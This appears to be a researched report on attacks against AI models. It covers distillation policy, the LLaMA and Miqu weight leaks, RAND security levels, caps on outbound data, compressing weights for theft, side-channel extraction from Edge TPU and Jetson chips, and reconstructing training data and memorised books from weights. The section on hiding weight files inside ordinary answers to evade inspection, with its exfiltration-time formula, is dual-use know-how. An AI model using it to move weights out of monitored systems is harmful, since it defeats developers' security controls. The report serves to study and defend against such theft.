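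The US government has threatened stronger action against distillation than it has taken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the government had put no company on that list over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill against the theft of American AI models.

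The subject is so unsettled that another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, calls for work on defining a distillation attack. Two House members introduced the bill in October, and it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to start working with companies on the definition and on voluntary standards for preventing such attacks, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). In November, two Republican committee chairmen published a report repeating the allegations against Chinese developers. The recommendations listed in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* are aimed at American users of Chinese models and include a ban on those models in federal systems.

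The measures closest to becoming law regulate chips and the equipment for making them, not distillation. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three such bills to the annual defence legislation. Anthropic maintains that restricting chips also limits distillation, because collecting and using answers on a large scale takes advanced hardware. That is plausible for a model the size of K3, but chip restrictions would not have stopped anyone from training the s1 student, which needed 16 chips for less than half an hour.

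## Taking the weight file or reading the hardware

A thief who copies the weight file gets the target model itself, without having to query it or train anything. Someone who reads the parameters off a chip while it runs the model could, in principle, get the same thing. Weight files have leaked publicly at least twice, but nobody appears to have shown that an attacker can recover a complete large model from a chip's emissions.

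### Two leaked files

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on applications case by case. A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, the leaker was most likely someone with early access.

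The link led to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads the files also shares pieces of them, so there was no central server to shut down. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Others put copies on GitHub and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests, which can remove a copy from a website but not from the computers of people who already have it. The four models had 118 billion parameters in total, or 236 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software for running LLaMA on a laptop. That July, Meta publicly released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

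The second leak came to light in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was his company's and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. The leaked file was a quantised version, which stored each parameter with fewer bits than the original, but it still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests, according to The Decoder. Mensch suggested that the uploader add an attribution but did not demand the file's removal. The file also carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral work out where it came from.

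Both companies had given their weight files to outsiders, and neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Once the files were shared, one careless person at any of the recipients could expose them.

### Stolen weights, code and documents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing the weights of a leading model. eSecurity Planet reported that the advisory US agencies issued in September 2026 concerns abilities extracted by distillation, not stolen files.

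People sometimes cite cases about other trade secrets as examples of weight theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. Those documents could help a rival build a data centre, but they contain no trained model. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. Code and training methods can save a competitor months of work, but it still has to pay for the training run.

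The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the files are safe. The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers wanted to share the models. A state or a competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and its owner might not notice the theft or prefer not to announce it.

### RAND's security levels

The standard reference on protecting weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American policy research organisation. They describe 38 ways to attack, in nine categories:

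- running unauthorised code, for example through a software flaw that the owner hasn't patched
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less protected copy
- AI-specific attacks, which include extraction and distillation through an API
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as side channels and wiretaps
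- physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover
- attacks on suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and placing an agent among job candidates.

The report then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
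| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. For the near term, they advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to detect insider threats. Mistral's early-access arrangement instead gave customers their own copies, each of which was one more place to steal the weights from.

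Developers have said more about the security they aim for than about the level they meet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced measures, including limits on outbound data, that it said would protect the weights from most non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically from that claim. The protection it described is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, though SL3 is meant to cover insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale directly and recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but outsiders can't tell from a recommendation what protection is in place.

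### How long it takes to get a file out

A weight file is far larger than most things that hackers steal, so a defender can slow its theft by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Copying it out takes about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but 200 days if the owner lets out only 10 GB a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that such a cap works however the attacker got in.

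Limiting outgoing data is difficult because customers' answers have to leave by the same route. Ten pages of text come to about 240,000 bits, so 10 GB covers ten pages a day for some 333,000 users. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 TB of text a day, more than the entire model. The provider can compress the text to allow a lower cap, and the 2026 paper argues that this favours the defender because text usually compresses better than weights. It also suggests that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer.

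Attackers can also compress the weight file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small the file can get if the thief is willing to repair the model afterwards. Commercial compression is limited to about a quarter of the original size because the model has to run quickly and well straight away. A thief can compress the file further and retrain the damaged model later.

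The method divides the weights into small groups, makes a limited list of typical groups and replaces each real group with the list position of the nearest typical one. For example, eight 16-bit weights take up 128 bits, but a position in a list of 256 typical groups takes up 8 bits, or one bit per weight, plus the space for the list. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times.

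The table applies the paper's compression levels to the one-trillion-parameter model under a cap of 10 GB a day. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Days to leave | Effect on the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 200 | None |
| 4 | 500 GB | 50 | Small, with ordinary commercial methods |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 38 | 7-billion-parameter model: 70.5 to 65.5 |
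| 1.5 | 188 GB | 19 | 7-billion-parameter model: 70.5 to 48.5 |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14 | 1.5-billion-parameter model: 56.5 to 54.9 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 1.25 | Not tested on any exam |

The most impressive result is at 1.15 bits, where the small model lost only 1.6 points after the team retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. A network with random weights and the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed file. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

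The case for larger models is much weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, perhaps because the team retrained it on only 50 million tokens. At 3.01 bits, the new method did no better than an existing one. The claim that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits, is based on the numerical difference between the original and compressed weights. The team never ran the compressed model, so nobody knows whether it would still work. On this evidence, an owner should assume that a thief would need weeks under the cap rather than 200 days, but has little reason yet to plan for a single day.

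#### Hiding the file in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also estimated an attacker's chances against a model the size they assumed for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. In their scenario, the attacker has already broken into the server, but the defender inspects everything that leaves it. The attacker therefore hides the weights inside ordinary answers to accounts they control. The number of days needed is

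T = Mc / (ENs)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

If 200,000 accounts each receive ten pages of text a day and a tenth of the data is usable, the attacker gets out 600 MB a day. At that rate, the uncompressed file would take 6,000 days, and a file compressed to one thirty-second of its size would take 188. If p is 0.1%, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one picture a day, the times fall to 118 days for the uncompressed file and 4 days for the compressed one, because a picture contains 50 times as much data as the ten pages of text.

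These figures are useful for comparing defences but not for predicting thefts. Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, and even the small model lost eight points with slightly less compression. The estimate also keeps p the same however much data the attacker sends, although 200,000 accounts behaving strangely should be easier to spot than 200.

Changing the weights has offered less protection than limiting the traffic. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less similar weights, which are harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10% larger. They also tried periodically rotating some of the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this for a single layer, because the rotations don't change certain products of the matrices. Recovering a whole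 model this way proved much harder.

None of this stops an insider who can plug in a drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB. The scenario explicitly excludes such people. A cap also would not have prevented the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, because the owners had already sent the files out.

### Reading a chip from outside

Side channels matter most for models in products that customers can take apart, such as cameras, drones and cars. If the weight file is unprotected, an attacker can copy it from storage. If it is encrypted, the chip still has to compute with the decrypted weights, so its electromagnetic emissions can reveal them.

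#### Architecture from a Google chip

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They used a Coral Dev Board, a single-board computer that contains the chip. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface with a probe to find where the useful signal was strongest, and recorded the emissions while the chip ran an unknown network.

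The team then identified the network one layer at a time. For the first layer, they loaded each of about 5,500 plausible designs onto the board, recorded its emissions and chose the design whose emissions best matched the unknown network's. They kept that layer fixed and repeated the procedure for the next. They had to work in order because each layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Testing every combination of just two layers would take about 30 million recordings, while identifying them one after the other takes about 11,000.

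The method got an average of 99.91% of the layer settings right across 18 image-processing models, and got every setting right in 14 of them. A typical mistake was to count 963 units in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the shortest model, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the longest, with 242, would take about a month.

Many modern networks have layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The emissions don't always show which two, and the experiments assumed that the attacker would guess correctly. The attack also recovers no weights. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, an announcement by the team's university, NC State, describes the result as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. That description overstates the result, because a network with the right layers but no trained weights can't do what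 the original does.

#### Weights from an Nvidia chip

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues targeted the weights of models running on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with graphics chips used in devices such as robots. They removed the heatsinks and placed a probe between components of the power supply near the chip. They assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture, perhaps from an attack like the one in their *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), which uses timing and emissions.

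A chip computes a layer's weighted sum in steps, multiplying one input by one weight at a time and adding each product to a running total. Its emissions vary slightly with the number of binary ones in each running total, so an attacker who knows the inputs can test guesses about one weight at a time.

Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker feeds in 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives the products 3, 9 and 15, which are 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary and contain two, two and four ones. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three ones. If the signal is about equally strong for the first two inputs and much stronger for the last, the weight is 3. Once the attacker knows the weight, they can calculate the running total and move on to the next one.

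In practice, each 16-bit weight had about 35,000 possible values, and many calculations ran at once, which made the signal very noisy. On the older board, the Jetson Nano, the team needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days. They recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image classifier, at about six minutes per weight. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer. That board stores weights in 8 bits, which leaves fewer values to try, but in later layers it combines four weights in a single step. The attacker has to guess all four at once, from about 4 billion possibilities, or choose inputs that cancel out three of the weights.

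Horvath and colleagues didn't extract a complete model, which they considered beyond their own computing resources but not those of a wealthy company or a state. The standard version of their target network has about 5.3 million parameters. If each parameter takes six minutes, one graphics card would need 60 years to extract them all, and a thousand cards would need about three weeks. At the same rate, extracting a trillion parameters would take a thousand cards 11,000 years.

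#### Why architecture is easier to read

The architecture determines how many operations a chip performs and in what order. A wider layer runs for longer, and a different type of layer produces a different pattern over thousands of measurements, so Kurian and colleagues needed only one recording of each candidate design. Changing a weight alters only a few bits in one operation and leaves the number and order of operations the same. An attacker can detect this change only by averaging over a huge number of runs. The architecture also has far fewer details to recover, since a network has tens or hundreds of layers but millions of weights.

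#### Data centres and countermeasures

Both attacks require someone to open the device and hold a probe close to the chip. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who recovered a network's inputs from the same Google chip in *Leaking at the Edge*, consider attacks that need such access infeasible in data centres. Horvath and colleagues expect that their method could be extended to large graphics chips by using several probes, but they didn't test this. A data-centre insider who could get that close to a running server would probably find it easier to copy the weight file.

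Manufacturers can shield the chip, add dummy operations or shuffle the order of the multiplications, so that the attacker can't tell which weight produced which signal. They can also mask the numbers with random values, but this slows the chip, which is a serious drawback in a car or drone that has to react immediately. Nvidia acknowledged Horvath and colleagues' findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but a camera maker can't do that after selling the camera.

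## What a model's parameters reveal about its training data

Training starts with random parameters and changes them slightly at every step. Each change is a sum of contributions from individual examples, so the final parameters are the starting values plus everything the examples added. An attacker can't simply work backward from this total to the examples, because each contribution also depended on the parameters at that moment, and the finished model contains no record of the intermediate steps. For some models, however, the final parameters satisfy an equation that doesn't involve those steps.

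For example, a linear classifier with two inputs computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" when the result is positive. Suppose its training data are (1, 0) and (3, 1), both labelled yes, and (0, 1), labelled no. If training continues long enough with the usual loss, the weights settle into the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. With these weights, the three points score 1, 2 and −1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are closest to the boundary. Subtracting the second of these points from the first gives the weights. The point (3, 1) is further away and does not affect their direction.

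An attacker who has only the weights (1, −1) can't identify the training data. A single point at (0.5, −0.5), labelled yes and counted twice, would give the same sum. Two weights provide only two equations, too few to determine several points with two coordinates each. A large neural network can have more parameters than there are numbers in its training data, which makes an attack possible.

### Reconstructing images from a classifier

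Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small image classifiers. They relied on a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) about ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training brings its parameters closer, apart from their overall scale, to a solution of

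θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(θ; x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

Here θ is the list of the parameters, Φ(θ; x) is the network's output for the input x, and each label y is 1 or −1. The gradient ∇Φ lists how fast the output changes as each parameter increases. The λ's are never negative, and they are zero except for the examples closest to the boundary, which are said to lie on the margin. In the linear classifier, the gradient is the input itself, and the λ's are 1 for the two nearest points and 0 for (3, 1).

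In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is the input image times the neuron's outgoing weight if the image activates the neuron, and zero otherwise. Each neuron's weights are therefore a mixture of the margin images that activate it, so a thousand neurons give a thousand mixtures to compare. If images A and B activate one neuron and only A activates another, comparing the two neurons' weights helps to isolate B.

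The attacker doesn't know the images or the λ's, so the attack searches for both:

1. Start with random images, at least twice as many as the training set could contain. Label half of them 1 and half −1, and give each a random λ.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the equation and measure its squared distance from the real parameters.
3. Adjust the pixels and the λ's to reduce that distance, with penalties for negative λ's and for pixels outside the range an image can have.

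Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points arranged on a circle, and the search found all 20. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 small images, which were either photographs of animals and vehicles or handwritten digits. The photograph network had about 4.07 million parameters, and its training images contained 1.54 million numbers. The search used 1,000 candidate images, or 3.07 million numbers, so there were still more equations than unknowns.

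The attack recovered dozens of training images from each network, somewhat noisy but clearly recognisable. The team measured quality with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and found that reconstructions scoring above about 0.4 looked like matches. The good matches were training images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Model inversion, an older method that searches for inputs that produce an extreme output, gave only blurry pictures typical of a class.

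These numbers are more favourable than a real attacker's would be. The team ran the search 100 times and got about 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. They then found the successes by comparing the candidates with the true training images. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) describes the same procedure in more detail, including a step that averages the candidates nearest to each true image before scoring the result. An attacker without the images would have to sort the candidates some other way.

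The networks were also unusual. They started with very small weights in the first layer and trained for a million passes over the data. The photograph classifier was right on only 77.6% of new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What later work added, and where the attack fails

Buzaglo and colleagues removed the need for unusual starting weights by using networks trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Training then settles where the shrinkage balances the gradients from the examples, so the parameters are again a weighted sum of those gradients. This holds for any smooth loss function, not only the one in the theorem. The team could therefore reconstruct images from models that predict a number, and from a small convolutional network on which the original attack had failed.

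More classes also made reconstruction easier, because more examples lie on the margin. From 500 photographs, the team recovered 101 good images with ten classes and 40 with two. The largest training set they attacked had 5,000 images. That network had hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, and the reconstructions were of lower quality. Success depends a good deal on the number of neurons per example. The team recovered all ten images from a modest network trained on ten, but no more than 8% from any two-class network trained on 500. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also reports better reconstructions from wider networks trained on 100 points.

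A 2023 method by Loo and colleagues for reconstructing training data needed the network's weights from both before and after training, according to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025). That paper claims that queries alone, without access to the parameters, are enough to reconstruct the training data of kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples.

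Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that the equation can have infinitely many false solutions. One way to construct them is to split a point in two. In the linear classifier, an attacker could replace (1, 0) with (101, 100) and (−99, −100), each with a λ of ½. Their average is (1, 0), and both score exactly 1. In a neural network, the new points must also switch on the same neurons as the old one. For networks with one hidden layer, the false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the real training data if those data leave some direction unused, as when a corner pixel is black in every picture.

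To test how much this matters, the team shifted all the pixel values in a set of photographs before training, then attacked the network without adjusting the search for the shift. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few photographs. After a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. In a test on artificial data, searches that started at the wrong scale satisfied the equation about as well as the others but ended much further from the true points.

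This is a serious objection to the claim that the equation alone reveals the data, but it matters less in practice because an attacker usually knows the range of pixel values. Keeping a shift secret might help, but Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might infer it from the model. They also conclude that more thoroughly trained networks are less vulnerable, whereas Haim's team got better reconstructions after longer training. The proof shows how far false solutions can lie from the real data, but it doesn't predict which solution a search will find. When attackers know the pixel range, the experiment is therefore better evidence of how training affects vulnerability.

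No one has scaled the method up to anything close to the size of a commercial model. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes these reconstruction attacks as limited to simple models and a few thousand training examples. Language models also provide too few equations to solve for all their training text. OpenAI trained the larger of its two *gpt-oss* models, which has 116.8 billion parameters, on trillions of tokens. Those parameters can't contain all that text, so researchers look for parts of it.

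### Clues in the gpt-oss vocabulary

A language model begins by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token. During training, text that contains a token changes that token's row. If the token never appears, weight decay should shrink its row towards zero. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a September 2025 post, measured the length of every row of this matrix in the published weights. About 936 rows had a length of around 2, compared with more than 200 for tokens such as "accordingly" and "code". The short rows belonged to tokens reserved for special purposes and to a few raw bytes, which probably never occurred in training, according to the post.

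That inference is fairly firm, but it doesn't reveal much. In principle, the short rows also show how long training lasted, since each step shrinks them by a fixed proportion, but calculating this requires the learning rate, which outsiders would have to guess.

The long rows are harder to interpret. Among tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, some of the longest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. These phrases became tokens because they were common in the text used to build the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), but that text may differ from the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) had already shown that vocabularies contain tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training, and developed an automatic way to find them.

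To find out which phrases the models had seen, the post's author asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate about 50 of them, four times each. A model receives a token as a single number, so it can't work out the meaning from the characters. GPT-5 translated 18 of the 49 phrases in the published table correctly every time. For 11 of the phrases, none of the five models ever gave a correct translation. Claude, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, got them all right, so the phrases weren't inherently difficult.

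Consistent recognition is reasonable evidence that a phrase appeared somewhere in a model's training. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves, because the same phrases also appear in lists of blocked words and in spam pages on GitHub. Phrases with more search results on GitHub were recognised more often, with a correlation of 0.448, but they may be more common everywhere.

Failure to recognise a phrase is even weaker evidence, since a model can see something once and not learn it. Many of the unrecognised phrases also had long rows, which the author couldn't explain, so a long row is not a reliable sign of frequent use. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's weights, so the conclusions about that model rest on its answers and a shared tokenizer.

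### Books inside open-weight models

Longer passages give stronger evidence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

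p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. A passage counted as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90% would reach only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The study then measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within the second half of at least one memorised passage.

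Anyone with the weights can do this calculation by running the passage through the model once and reading off all 50 probabilities. If an attacker can see only generated text, it would take about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see a continuation with a probability of 0.1%.

Most models had memorised little of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows the coverage of two novels at higher thresholds. All three models were trained on both books.

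| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
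| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Averages don't show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books. The result for a given book also depends on how much context the model gets. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800.

Cooper and colleagues generated almost all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program kept feeding the model its own output and added the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They present this as an extreme case.

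To check that the threshold didn't count lucky guesses, they ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to 0.1%, which suggested that the threshold was stricter than necessary. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) later looked for a better one in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, removed older quoted material from the newer book, and used the highest probability among the remaining passages as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

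By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of it word for word. A passage at the highest threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Someone who can only collect the model's answers would therefore miss much of what the weights reveal about a book. The exact percentage memorised is somewhat uncertain, though, because each threshold depends on a single comparison book and on which quotations the researchers removed from it.

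Closed models memorise books too. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning three commercial models on one author's work made them reproduce passages by unrelated authors. The models tended to memorise the same parts of the same books. About 61% of the recovered passages didn't appear word for word in two large collections of web text, while 80 of the 81 books tested were in known collections of pirated books. The paper calls this strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete copies. It also shows that a customer who can fine-tune a model may uncover text that ordinary queries don't, even without access to the weights.

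### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The simplest membership inference attacks check how well the model predicts a record, which an attacker can measure through an API that returns probabilities. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack depends only on the model's prediction error for that record, so access to the parameters would not improve it.

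*ImpMIA* works directly from the parameters, using the same kind of equation as Haim's attack. The attacker starts with a pool of candidate records and looks for those whose gradients best add up to the model's weights. Choosing among real records is much easier than searching through all possible images. But the method depends on having the right candidates, and in the ideal case it can't detect an example with a λ of zero, such as (3, 1) in the linear classifier.

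The main advantage of having a language model's weights is being able to calculate the probability of any text, as often as one likes and without the provider noticing. Many APIs no longer return this probability for text the user supplies. Even with the weights, it is often hard to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, a task called membership inference. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several attacks on the openly published Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that most barely did better than guessing. A language model is typically trained on each document only a few times, among billions of others, so one document seldom has a measurable effect. Near-copies also make it unclear what counts as a member, since the training data may include the same news article from another site with a different headline.

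Duan and colleagues traced some apparent successes at identifying a model's training texts to differences in the texts' dates. Researchers often use texts from before the model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and later texts as non-members. The later texts mention new people and events, so they are harder to predict whether or not the model memorised the earlier ones.

A model can also produce a text it hasn't memorised, if the text is easy to predict or the prompt gives it away. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 by searching for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. The search worked for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which might suggest memorisation, but it also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training had ended.

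Their remedy is to run the same test on text known to be outside the training data and measure how often it passes. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it was trained on and 5,000 newer ones. When the model had to continue a passage for ten tokens, it was exactly right for 7.54% of the training passages, compared with an expected rate of 1.84% for the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long exact match is much better evidence of memorisation.

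This comparison has its own weakness: the newer passages come from entries dated 2024, and the others from 2021 to 2023. If recent topics are harder to predict, the baseline is too low and the test overstates memorisation. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the two groups match. The method can support a claim that a model was trained on a text, but it can't rule this out, because a passage that fails the test may still have been in the training data.

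### Which copies carry the data with them

An exact copy of a model's weights contains everything the original does, including any training text it memorized. The weights of Llama 1 65B, one of the models in the table, leaked in 2023. Everyone who downloaded them also received about a quarter of *Harry Potter*, in passages that the model reproduces at least 1% of the time.

A functionally equivalent copy of a ReLU network may leak as much training data as the original. Queries don't reveal the scale of each neuron's weights, and Haim's equation holds only at the right scale. But in a network with one hidden layer that satisfies the equation, the squares of a neuron's incoming weights and bias add up to the square of its outgoing weight. An attacker could therefore rescale each neuron to meet this condition and then search for the images. This is a deduction from the formula; Haim's and Buzaglo's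 experiments began with the original weights. The digit classifier that Carlini's team extracted in 2020 has 100,480 parameters, which would give enough equations for at most 128 images.

A single layer reveals much less than the whole model. In Haim and colleagues' image classifiers, at most three or four of the first layer's 1,000 neurons had weights resembling a training image, whereas the full attack recovered dozens of images. In a simulation, *Pandora's White-Box* tested membership inference on language models using only the last layer. The gpt-oss analysis also used one matrix, and a stolen last layer might support a similar analysis. Tokens that never appeared in training tend to have similar rows in that layer, and those rows would remain similar under the unknown transformation that the 2024 attack leaves in place. The attacks on OpenAI's models did not test this.

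A distilled copy is trained on the target's answers rather than its data, so Haim's equation would at best reveal the attacker's own queries. The copy can still leak some information about the original data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on distilled models and found that distillation alone gave the teacher's training data only limited protection. The attacks could succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher on the records in question, because those records also affected its answers to related inputs. The attacks worked best when the student's training inputs resembled the teacher's. A copied medical classifier is therefore a greater concern than a language model distilled on programming problems, which has little chance of learning a novel that the original memorised.

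## What the difference between two versions of a model reveals

A single model's parameters combine the effects of all its training examples, so it is hard to separate one example from the rest. But owners keep changing their models to add recent data, delete records on request or fine-tune them for a particular job. An attacker who has the versions from before and after a change can subtract one set of parameters from the other, which cancels much of what the two versions have in common.

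The same thing happens with averages. Suppose a company reports that its 100 employees earn 50,000 on average. One person leaves, and the average for the remaining 99 is 49,500. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that the total fell from 5,000,000 to 4,900,500, so the person who left earned 99,500.

### One training step on one record

A linear model with three inputs predicts a number w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. For a record with inputs x and correct answer y, the squared loss is ½(y − w·x)². One training step on that record changes the weights by

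Δw = η(y − w·x)x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the model's error, y − w·x, are both single numbers, so the change is just the record multiplied by some factor. If the weights change by (0.2, −0.4, 0.6), the record must be proportional to (1, −2, 3).

The record could still be (2, −4, 6) or any other multiple. Most linear models include a constant term, which removes this doubt because it acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. If the constant rose by 0.2, the factor is 0.2 and the record is (1, −2, 3). An attacker who knows that the learning rate was 0.1 can also work out that the error was 2, so the correct answer was 2 higher than the old model's prediction. A record that the old model predicted perfectly would leave the parameters unchanged, because its error is zero.

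### Reading an update from the answers

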